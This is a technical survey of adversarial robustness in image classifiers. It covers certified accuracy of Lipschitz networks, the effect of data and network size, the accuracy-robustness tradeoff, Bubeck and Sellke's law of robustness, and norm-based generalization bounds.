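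Even if the gains from width continued, another 20 points would take about eleven doublings, or 2,000 times as many parameters. On the full ImageNet, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy by only 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 at radius 36/255. Larger networks alone are therefore unlikely to bring certified accuracy close to the clean accuracy of ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which is above 80%.

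On CIFAR-10, a larger network is not always more robust. When LipNeXt was trained without generated images, quadrupling its parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified robust accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small data set. With generated images, doubling the parameters to 512 million improved every result. Clean accuracy reached 92.7%, nearly the 93.0% of Chiron and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18. The remaining shortfall is mostly in certified accuracy, which is 11 points below clean accuracy even at 36/255.

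### What more data adds

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes over the smaller subsets to keep computation equal. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255. Additional computation on the same images helped much less.

Generated images are an easy way to enlarge the training set. Altstidl and colleagues trained a network of LOT layers with them and raised the best certified accuracy at 36/255 by almost 4 percentage points, to 69.05%. The extra images also acted as a regularizer. Removing dropout, a standard guard against overfitting, worsened SortNet's results when it trained only on the original images but improved them when generated images were added.

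Generated images help less than Prach and Lampert's rule would suggest. Adding 4 million of them to CIFAR-10's 50,000 images doubles the dataset more than six times. At 5 points per doubling, that would add over 30 points, but BRONet gained 7.7. Prach and Lampert also found diminishing returns when they added generated images without enlarging the network, and suggest that the images' lower quality may contribute. They also point out that, in earlier work, Hu and colleagues filtered their generated images with a model trained on 940 million images. Results that use those images therefore depend on much more than CIFAR-10.

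### Why robust classification needs so much data

Lai and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks lack the capacity to give every image a large margin. They support this with a theorem that the training loss is at least the test error minus terms that grow with the network's complexity. But their bound on complexity is too loose to establish the claim. With this bound, the amount subtracted for L = 1 and margins up to 2 is the average Euclidean length of an image. That length is far greater than 1 on CIFAR-10, so the lower bound on the training loss is negative.

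Prach and Lampert's experiments are also evidence against this explanation. A fully connected network of AOL layers achieved almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, even at radius 1, but did much worse on new images. Current networks can therefore fit the available data robustly, although a much larger data set might require larger networks.

The architecture doesn't prevent high ordinary accuracy either. By changing only the loss, Prach and Lampert trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture to 93.2% clean accuracy with no certified robustness at radius 36/255, or to 76.8% clean accuracy with 61.7% certified robust accuracy.

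An artificial problem illustrates the need for data. Each input has d − 1 coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and a last coordinate equal to δ or −δ, where δ is tiny. The sign of the last coordinate gives the label, so an ordinary classifier can be perfect using that coordinate alone. An attack of length δ can set it to zero, so a robust classifier has to use the other coordinates. These also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule that assigns a label to each of their 2^(d−1) combinations. A perfect robust classifier exists, but learning it requires examples of nearly all the combinations.

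CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this property. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still classified 85% of the test images correctly, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified robust accuracy of only 9%. Ordinary networks can therefore learn from faint patterns that a small perturbation would erase. A robust network has to learn from stronger patterns, and this evidence suggests that it needs more examples to generalize from them. Human vision suggests that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, so robust networks may be able to match the accuracy of ordinary ones, but CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images may be too few for that.

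## Whether robustness requires a small Lipschitz constant

According to *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025), networks with smaller Lipschitz constants "are expected to be more robust against adversarial attacks". Luo and colleagues also describe Lipschitz continuity as governing robustness. This common claim combines four assumptions: a small constant makes a network robust, a robust network must have a small constant, real classes lie far enough apart for a smooth function to separate them, and the answer should stay the same throughout a ball around each image.

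### Small constants and small margins

A constant function has Lipschitz constant L = 0, but *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) points out that it is useless for prediction. A small Lipschitz constant improves robustness only if the margins do not shrink with it.

Abuduweili and Liu (2024) overlook this condition in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*. They derive a formula for the expected Lipschitz constant of a network with random weights, which grows as α^M for weight spread α and M layers, and infer that a larger spread makes the network less robust. However, their formula assumes that all biases are zero. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight only multiplies every score by 2^M. Like rescaling AlexNet's last layer, this leaves the predictions and the certified radii unchanged.

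In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and Huang (2020) tested whether reducing the norms of a network's layers makes it more robust. They trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, a cap on each layer's singular values, or a penalty on each layer's norm. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack, first allowing it to change each colour value by at most one grey level. When the limit was four grey levels, the attack changed almost all of the networks' answers.

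Regularization did not consistently improve ResNet-18's accuracy under attack, which was 37.0% without it. The strongest weight decay in the main comparison lowered this to 28.2%, and one of the norm penalties lowered it to 20.0%, although clean accuracy hardly changed. With singular values capped at 1.5, accuracy under attack was 43.2%. It was 35.2% with a cap of 0.5 and 44.1% with a cap of 0.1.

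These networks contained batch normalization, whose scaling factors sometimes became very large as the norms of the other layers shrank. Liang and Huang therefore repeated the test with a limit of 5 on the norm of each batch normalization layer, and robustness remained low. But 17 such layers in succession, as in ResNet-18, can still stretch distances by a factor of 5¹⁷, or almost 10¹². The experiment is good evidence that mild penalties on layer norms do not produce robustness, but Liang and Huang did not test networks whose product bound is small compared with their margins.

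Liang and Huang also attacked a network of BCOP layers, which has a small Lipschitz constant. Its accuracy was 8.4% against changes of up to eight grey levels, compared with 59.5% for the best defences of the time. This comparison puts the BCOP network at a disadvantage because its constant applies to Euclidean distance, not to the largest change in any colour value.

### Large constants in robust networks

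The argument that large layer norms harm robustness assumes that large norms give the network a large global Lipschitz constant, that a large global constant implies a large local constant near the data, and that the scores then change enough to alter the prediction. Liang and Huang show that the first two assumptions can fail.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but this bound can be very loose when consecutive layers cancel. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1,000 and deletes the second, and the next layer deletes the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 1,000. The output is always zero, so the Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product bound is a million.

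For the second, they prove that a perfectly robust network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. In an ordinary classifier, scaling up the scores would increase the constant without changing any prediction. Their network's scale is fixed because it outputs a single number and predicts the nearest class label. They assume that images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, so the balls of radius ε around them do not overlap. A large enough network can then output the correct label, to within 0.1, throughout every ball. They also add two boxes far from the data and require the network's outputs on one to differ from those on the other by at least 1. Moving the boxes closer together makes the slope between them arbitrarily steep without affecting any prediction near an image.

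The steep region in this proof lies at pixel values around 3, where no valid image exists. The proof therefore shows that robustness does not require a small global constant, and Liang and Huang conclude that local smoothness matters instead. But a robust network does not need a small local constant either. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of two training points of different classes and a classifier whose output jumps halfway between them. The classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet its prediction at each point is stable up to half the distance to the other. The score gap can even drop steeply well inside the ball without changing the prediction, for example if it falls abruptly from 1 to 0.1 and then stays there.

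Liang and Huang also measured layer norms in networks trained with three kinds of adversarial training. The norms were similar to those in ordinary networks, and much larger in some architectures, although the adversarially trained networks were far more robust. This is strong evidence against using layer norms to rank networks by robustness. Liang and Huang did not measure local Lipschitz constants or margins, so the adversarially trained networks may still have had small local constants relative to their margins.

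They also argue that a small global Lipschitz constant could reduce accuracy, because no 1-Lipschitz function can closely fit 1/x between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches −4. This is a problem for regression but not for classification, where the scores can be rescaled.

### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

A more serious objection is that the data may not allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a constructed problem. Each example has a label y, equal to 1 or −1. The first coordinate equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise. The other d coordinates are Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η can be as small as 3/√d.

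With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, so each of these coordinates is almost useless by itself. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01 and has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every coordinate by 2η = 0.06 can move the mean from ηy to −ηy, which gives the average the wrong sign 99.9% of the time.

If the first coordinate of an attacked example is correct, the example now looks exactly like an unattacked example of the other class with a misleading first coordinate. To withstand the attack, a classifier would have to misclassify the unattacked one. Misleading examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with an overall error rate of δ can misclassify at most a share δ/0.05 of them. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most

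0.95 × δ/0.05 = 19δ.

A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack comes from the data distribution.

Whether this applies to photographs depends on how close their classes are. In the construction, the attack is as large as the distance between the two class means, and the classes overlap because Gaussian noise is unbounded. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between classes in four image collections. The table gives each distance as the largest difference in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

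| Images | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| House numbers | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

These figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every row, the distances are more than twice the attack size, so the balls around images of different classes do not overlap.

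Yang and colleagues then construct a robust classifier for any classes that are at least 2r apart. The score of class i is the distance from x to the nearest member of that class, divided by r:

f_i(x) = dist(x, class i)/r.

The classifier predicts the class with the lowest score. Moving x by some amount changes its distance to a class by at most that amount, so each score has Lipschitz constant at most 1/r. At an image of class y, f_y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. At any point less than r from the image, f_y is below 1 and the other scores are above 1, so the prediction remains correct.

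Yang and colleagues state the Lipschitz bound for balls around the data, but the same argument proves it everywhere. If some classifier is correct throughout a ball of radius r around every image, balls of different classes cannot overlap, so the classes must be at least 2r apart. The distance-based classifier is then just as robust on those images, with Lipschitz constant 1/r and margin 2, even though the original classifier may be very steep.

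### Smoothness and robustness in trained networks

Yang and colleagues also estimated how smooth trained networks are. For each test image, they searched the attack ball for the point with the largest ratio of total score change to largest pixel change, then averaged these ratios over the images. The table compares several training methods and gives accuracies in per cent. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the outputs for an image and its perturbed copy, and the TRADES weight sets the strength of this penalty.

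| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | Under attack | Local constant | Restricted ImageNet: clean | Under attack | Local constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 0.0 | 426 | 93.5 | 7.9 | 32,229 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7 | 21.3 | 29 | 88.5 | 62.1 | 887 |
| Adversarial | 83.5 | 43.5 | 26 | 90.3 | 82.3 | 288 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 85.0 | 43.7 | 28 | 92.3 | 79.9 | 2,145 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.5 | 48.6 | 13 | 88.9 | 82.1 | 201 |

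Ordinary networks have by far the largest local constants and the lowest accuracy under attack. Among the other methods, the constant and accuracy under attack are much less closely related. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty and the weaker version of TRADES give almost the same constant, but TRADES is twice as accurate under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, the constant for weaker TRADES is seven times that for adversarial training, but its accuracy under attack is only about 2 points lower. One likely reason is that the measure ignores margins. It is also an average found by a short search, so it can miss steep directions.

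Later comparisons fit the broad pattern. In 2025 Xu and Sivaranjani compared an ordinary MNIST classifier with one trained for robustness, and the networks' certified local bounds matched how often attacks within the same radii succeeded. The two small CIFAR-10 networks that Newhouse and colleagues attacked also fit the pattern. The two networks in each comparison were also trained differently, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the Lipschitz constant.

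In practice, a network's predictions can also be stable without its scores being smooth. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) studies saliency maps, which use a network's gradients to show the pixels its output responds to most. Adversarial training made these maps more stable when noise was added to the input, but it could make them less stable relative to changes in the output. The training objective rewards correct answers throughout the ball around each input but does not force the gradient to vary smoothly there.

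### Learning a smooth classifier from finite data

A smooth and accurate classifier can exist without anyone being able to find it. Yang and colleagues' construction uses the distance to every possible image of a class, but a training set contains only some of them. Applied to the training images alone, the construction becomes the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the closest training image. This classifier is accurate only if images that are close in pixel values usually belong to the same class.

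Yang and colleagues showed that a network can represent a robust classifier for CIFAR-10. When they included the test images in robust training, the network classified 99.99% of those images correctly under attack. When they used only the training images, adversarial training achieved about 93% accuracy under attack on those images and 43.5% on the test images. Adding dropout to the stronger version of TRADES raised its accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and lowered its local Lipschitz constant from 13 to 8. With plain adversarial training, however, dropout raised the constant and slightly lowered accuracy under attack.

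Prach and Lampert make the limit precise with an artificial problem in which a tiny last coordinate reveals the label and an arbitrary rule links the label to the other, large coordinates. The classes are well separated, because examples with different labels differ by 2 in at least one large coordinate. But with 23 coordinates, the 22 large ones have about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Any learning method therefore has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over all possible rules.

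Prach and Lampert also prove that enough data always solves the problem for bounded inputs. If a classifier with robustness radius δ exists, measuring distance by the largest change in any coordinate, the nearest-neighbour method reaches 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2 with 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples, where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values and a δ of eight grey levels, this is about 10⁴⁶²⁵ examples. Real images have far more structure than the theorem assumes, so this number does not predict how many examples they need, but class separation alone does not guarantee that fewer would suffice.

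Separation in a sample also doesn't prove that the underlying classes never overlap, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. If they do overlap, reducing the error under attack can lower ordinary accuracy, however much data is available. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, part of the error under attack remains even when the distribution is fully known. The conflict between robustness and accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues described therefore exists for some distributions, but the measured distances suggest that it isn't what limits current networks on these four image collections.

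### When the answer should change

These results all rest on the assumption that the correct label is the same throughout the ball. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes within the ball that change an image's true class. A classifier that labels the original image correctly and is provably stable within the ball must mislabel the changed image.

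Their automated method starts with an MNIST digit and finds the closest training image of a different class, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then moves the digit towards that image as far as the limit on change per pixel allows. The researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, 37% of the automated alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. At 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%.

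The researchers then tested a network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 automated examples, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it counts the original label as right throughout the ball.

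The distances Yang and colleagues measured already suggest that a radius of 0.4 is too large. Their two closest MNIST training images of different classes are 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.4 around them overlap, and no classifier can be correct throughout both. A radius can also be too large when the balls do not overlap. On CIFAR-10, the measured distance would allow a radius of 27 grey levels, but Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding by Sharif and colleagues that changes of 25 can reliably fool human labellers. The distances are measured only between images in the dataset, which may not include an altered image that people would assign to another class.

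Robust training can also make this problem worse. On the successful alterations at radius 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. Networks could become too invariant because MNIST contains robust but misleading patterns. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in this data set and is barely affected by small changes, but it does not make a digit an 8.

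Current 1-Lipschitz networks for photographs are usually certified at Euclidean radii of 36/255 or 1, which are much smaller than the changes in Tramèr and colleagues' examples. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet picture took a change of 19. But random noise of the same length was imperceptible, so no single Euclidean radius can include all the harmless changes and exclude all the meaningful ones. A distance that always ranked images of the same class as closer than images of different classes would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as classifying every image correctly, because a nearest-neighbour classifier using it would never be wrong.

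### The corrected claim

Robustness within distance r of an input requires only that the input's top class keep the highest score at every point within that distance. Local Lipschitz constants that are small relative to the margin guarantee this, but a network can be robust without them. The radius r should be small enough that the correct label doesn't change within it.

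## Lipschitz constants, network size and generalization

A network needs enough parameters to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a lower limit on that number in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. If a network with p parameters fits n noisy labels on inputs with d coordinates, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

ε√(nd/p),

up to constant and logarithmic factors, where ε measures how closely the network fits the noise. Fitting n labels by any means takes about n parameters, so fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many.

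### What the theorem assumes

The n inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and the labels lie between −1 and 1. Let g(x) be the average label at x, and let σ² be the labels' mean squared distance from that average. The theorem assumes that σ² is positive and applies to any function whose mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² − ε. Since g has an error of about σ², such a function must have fitted some of the noise. The law can fail without noise, because g then fits the data exactly and may be smooth with few parameters.

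The parameters must also lie in a bounded range, which may grow as a power of n and d, and a small change to them must change the outputs only slightly. Without these conditions, a single parameter with enough digits could store all n labels. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law.

The remaining assumption is isoperimetry. A distribution is c-isoperimetric if every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L satisfies, for every t ≥ 0,

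P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

The uniform distribution on a sphere of radius 1 has this property with c near 1, as does a Gaussian whose coordinates each have variance 1/d. With d = 3,072 and c = L = 1, the function differs from its average by 0.1 or more for fewer than one input in two million. A smooth function is therefore almost constant on such data. Bubeck and Sellke also allow mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, for example with one distribution for each class.

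### Counting functions against noise

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips, 1 or −1, so that σ² = 1. If a function f takes values between −1 and 1 and has an error of at most 1 − ε, then the average of y_i f(x_i) over the training data is at least ε/2, so f must correlate with the coin flips.

If f is fixed before the data are drawn, isoperimetry implies that each f(x_i) typically lies within about L/√d of the average value of f. That average contributes little to the correlation, because the labels nearly cancel. The rest of the correlation is an average of n random terms of size about L/√d, and it reaches ε/2 with probability at most about exp(−C·ndε²/L²), for some constant C.

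Any of the many functions in a network class might fit by chance. Rounding each parameter to a fine grid leaves about e^(p·log(…)) distinct functions, where the logarithm depends on the range of the parameters and the fineness of the grid. If p times this logarithm is much smaller than ndε²/L², then most likely none of the functions fits. A fit is therefore likely only if p times the logarithm is at least comparable to ndε²/L², and solving this condition for L gives the law.

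A simple construction has the same scaling. Random points on the sphere are about √2 apart in high dimensions, so a function can have a separate bump at each training input, with the label as its height. Storing the centres takes nd numbers. Storing only k coordinates of each centre reduces the number of parameters to p = nk. Distances measured in those coordinates are smaller by a factor of √(d/k), so the bumps must be steeper by the same factor, which equals √(nd/p).

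### The numbers for CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of dimension d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. Up to constant factors, a network needs that many parameters for a Lipschitz constant near 1, and a hundredth as many, about 1.5 million, for one near 10. In the construction with bumps, the smaller network stores about 31 coordinates of each image.

The omitted constants are large. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512 in the bound. When a network perfectly fits coin-flip labels, this version guarantees a Lipschitz constant above 1 only if the network has at most about 150 parameters. The theorem therefore establishes how the Lipschitz constant scales with n, d and p, and the figure of 154 million is an extrapolation.

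The scale of the inputs also matters, because the law assumes inputs of length about 1, while a CIFAR-10 photograph with pixels between 0 and 1 typically lies about 14 from the average image. A constant of 1 in the law's units is therefore 1/14 in pixel units. A two-class score of 1 or −1 with this constant would keep its sign for any change of length less than 14, which is about the distance from the photograph to the average image. Certifying the same score at radius 36/255 only requires a constant of at most about 7 in pixel units, or 98 in the law's units, for which the formula gives about 16,000 parameters. The law therefore barely constrains certified networks at the radii in current use. This agrees with Prach and Lampert's finding that such networks can already fit their training images robustly.

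Bubeck and Sellke compared their law of robustness with experiments in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry and colleagues, 2018). On MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke replaced the 784 pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, because digits vary in far fewer ways than pixels can. With 60,000 images, the law then requires 1 to 10 million parameters. They called the comparison highly speculative, partly because Madry and colleagues measured accuracy on new images, under attacks that limited how much any single pixel could change.

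Bubeck and Sellke assumed that ImageNet's effective dimension is about a hundredth of the 200,000 values in each image. With 14 million images, they estimated that robust models need at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, and suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small. The estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope et al., 2021) puts it at about 40 for ImageNet, which would reduce the estimate to 560 million parameters, fewer than the 2 billion in the largest LipNeXt.

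### Real data

Photographs are far from isoperimetric. If c were near 1, no direction could account for much more than 1/3,072 of the variance of CIFAR-10, but a single direction, roughly overall brightness, accounts for more than a quarter. Treating each class as a separate component doesn't solve this, because brightness also varies within classes.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the isoperimetry assumption. For any distribution of inputs of length at most 1, they prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of about ε√(n/p), which is smaller than the original by a factor of √d. Smooth fitting might then take only about n parameters. As evidence, they cite networks with a million parameters that can robustly fit CIFAR-10. But these networks are also consistent with the original law, because robust fitting at the usual attack sizes does not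 require a Lipschitz constant near 1.

They also prove a bound of about εn^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters. When many points fill a low-dimensional space, some lie close together with different labels, so any function that fits them must be steep. For 50,000 inputs, n^(1/d) is 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions and about 3 in ten dimensions. A low effective dimension reduces the number of parameters that the law requires, but it can rule out very smooth fits at any network size.

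Real labels also contain much less noise than coin flips. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in widely used data sets are wrong. If the labels are 1 and −1 and 3.3% of them are flipped at random, σ² is 0.13, and ε cannot exceed σ². The number of parameters needed for a given Lipschitz constant scales with ε², so this number falls by a factor of about 60.

Peter assumes only exponential concentration, a weaker condition under which the probability of a deviation t is at most 2 exp(−t√d/(L√c)). In the earlier example with t = 0.1, this bound is 0.8% instead of less than one in two million. The original rate still holds as long as p times the logarithmic factor is at most about 61n. Smooth fitting in high dimensions needs larger networks, for which he proves only a lower bound of about ε√d·n/p. He also constructs distributions for which this weaker bound is the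 right one in very large classes.

The table shows how much these assumptions matter for n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Assumption | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant | Parameters at which the bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetric inputs, coin-flip labels | √(nd/p) | 154 million |
| Isoperimetric inputs, 3.3% of labels flipped | 0.13√(nd/p) | 2.5 million |
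| Exponential concentration, coin-flip labels | √d·n/p | 2.8 million |
| Any inputs of length at most 1, coin-flip labels | √(n/p) | 50,000 |

### Necessary but not sufficient

A large network can satisfy the law's condition and still be fragile. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) analyses two models fitted by least squares. It measures sensitivity as the length of a test input times the length of the gradient at that input, which compares the change in the output with the relative change in the input.

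The random features model is a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer and trained output weights. For common activations such as tanh, its sensitivity grows at least as fast as n^(1/6), however many units it has. The proof requires the input dimension to be large enough compared with n. The other model, the neural tangent kernel, replaces a network with its linear approximation around the initial weights. If the activation is even (equal at z and −z), the sensitivity is at most about √(nd/p), which matches the law. Adding parameters therefore helps only if training can use them to make the function smoother, as seems to happen in the widest networks that Khromov and Singh measured.

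### Extensions to other networks and losses

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj originally conjectured the law for two-layer networks with m units and no limit on the weights, where it becomes √(n/m). *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise linear activations, with inputs drawn from a sphere or a Gaussian.

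Unbounded weights leave infinitely many parameter settings to count, so Shmalo counts functions instead. A unit α·ReLU(u·x − t), with u of length 1, changes the slope by α where it switches on. A function with Lipschitz constant L can change its slope by at most 2L, so |α| is at most 2L unless another unit switches at the same place. Units that switch at the same place can be merged. Large weights can therefore cancel only if an equivalent network with small weights exists. The argument fails on a circle, where units switch at isolated points.

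For convolutional networks, this bound depends on the number of places where the slope changes, rather than the number of parameters. A layer of 64 filters applied at 1,024 positions can have 65,536 such places, so the bound is √(50,000/65,536), which is less than 1. If the weights are bounded, Bubeck and Sellke's version is much stronger. With 3 × 3 filters on colour images and one output weight per unit, the network has about 67,000 parameters, and their bound is about 48.

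*A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (2024) extends the theorem from squared error to a family of losses called Bregman divergences and to outputs with several coordinates. Peter describes an extension to sparse networks by Kumar, Luo and Sellke, in which the parameter count must include the information about the data contained in the choice of deleted weights.

A classifier's scores can be rescaled freely, so von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They prove that a classifier that fits noisy labels needs about nd parameters to keep this distance large. In their experiments, the distance at which attacks succeeded grew with width in networks trained to at least 99% training accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The experiments support the direction of the relationship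 but don't test the factor of d.

### From fitting to generalization

The count of functions also gives a generalization bound. For isoperimetric data, the gap between training and test error for a class of functions with p parameters and Lipschitz constant L is at most about the larger of 1/√n and L√(p/(nd)). The usual bound from counting parameters is √(p/n), so smoothness allows about d/L² times as many parameters for the same bound.

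A smooth function that fits noisy labels still generalizes badly, with or without an attack. If the function has mean squared training error R and Lipschitz constant L, an attack of length ρ changes each output by at most Lρ, so the training error under attack is at most (√R + Lρ)². The test error is at least the variance of the label noise, σ², because new labels contain new noise. With R = 0, Lρ = 0.1 and σ² = 0.25, the training error under attack is at most 0.01, while the test error is at least 0.25. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap to connect robust generalization to a lower bound of order n^(1/d) on the Lipschitz constant. That bound is hardly informative in thousands of dimensions.

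### The spectral margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) derived a bound for classifiers from the norms of a network's layers in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. With high probability, the error rate on new inputs is at most the share of training inputs with a margin of γ or less, plus a small sampling term and, up to constants and logarithms,

B·R/(γ√n), where R = (Π_i ‖W_i‖₂) · (Σ_i (‖W_i − M_i‖_{2,1}/‖W_i‖₂)^(2/3))^(3/2).

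The parts have the following meanings:

- B is the root-mean-square length of the training inputs.
- γ is a margin threshold that one can choose after training. A larger γ reduces this term but increases the share of training inputs that fall below the threshold.
- The product of the norms ‖W_i‖₂ is the product bound for a ReLU network. Dividing it by γ cancels any rescaling of the scores.
- M_i is a reference matrix chosen before training, such as zero or the initial weights. The norm ‖·‖_{2,1} adds up the lengths of a matrix's rows, one for each unit, so the sum measures how far the weights are from the reference matrices.

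Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and with random ones. The product of the layer norms grew during training and closely tracked the gap between training and test error. It kept growing after the network had fitted all the training labels, but dividing it by the margins removed most of this growth. Normalized margins were much smaller with random labels than with correct ones, and larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, so the bound distinguishes easy data from hard data.

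The generalization bound is numerically far too large to limit an error rate, even when every layer is orthogonal. For ten orthogonal layers with 1,000 units each and every M_i set to zero, the product is 1 and each matrix has 1,000 rows of length 1, so R = 10^(3/2) × 1,000, or about 32,000. With B = 14, a margin of 0.2 and 50,000 images, the term is about 9,900, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 1 would take about 5 × 10¹² images. The looseness of the product bound makes the term even larger in ordinary networks, but it does not contribute in this example.

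Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the weight norms grew so fast with the size of the training set that bounds of this kind increased while the test error fell. Von Berg and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues' comparison of more than forty measures, in which many norm-based measures correlated negatively with generalization.

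### Using shared weights in convolutional networks

Another drawback of the sum of row lengths is that, for a convolutional layer, it grows with the image size, because the layer's large matrix repeats the filters at every position. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 36,864 weights, but on a 32 × 32 image its matrix has 65,536 rows.

Long and Sedghi (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, count the filter weights instead. Let P be the total number of weights, and let β be the sum over layers of the distance between the trained and initial layers, measured by the spectral norm of the difference between their large matrices. If the initial layers have norm 1, the inputs have length at most 1 and the loss has Lipschitz constant λ, the generalization gap is at most about

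√(P(β + log λ)/n)

when β is at least 5. The bound does not depend on the number of pixels.

The proof covers the possible filters with a fine grid. The grid has only P dimensions, because repeating a filter across the image adds no free parameters. If layer i moves by β_i, its norm is at most 1 + β_i, and the product of these norms is at most e^β. A small change to one filter can therefore change the output by at most about e^β times as much, so the grid must be finer by that factor. The bound depends on the logarithm of the grid's size, which turns e^β into β. Bartlett and colleagues' bound instead contains the product of the norms itself.

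For ten of the layers above, P is 368,640, so √(P/n) is 2.7 for 50,000 images. The bound is therefore also uninformative for networks with many more weights than training examples, unless the weights stay very close to their initial values.

### Adversarial examples in random networks

Before training, one can calculate how close adversarial examples are. Suppose the score is linear, f(x) = w·x, and the d weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d. The Lipschitz constant is the length of w, which is about 1. The score at x typically has size of only about ‖x‖/√d, because most of x is perpendicular to w. So even with this small Lipschitz constant, the score changes sign at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, which is 1.8% of the input's length for d = 3,072.

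Deep random networks behave similarly. Daniely and Shacham proved this for fully connected ReLU networks whose layers get narrower. Bartlett and colleagues later relaxed the restriction on width, and Montanari and Wu then removed it. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) reviews these proofs and extends the result to convolutional networks.

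His input has n positions with d channels each, which form a d × n matrix X. Suppose that the first layer is a random convolution whose distribution does not change under rotation, and that every activation is odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z). The later layers can have any form and size. Then for every τ > 0, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), either the output at X is zero or it changes sign within a distance of

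τ‖X‖₂/√(d − 2),

where ‖X‖₂ is the spectral norm and d is even.

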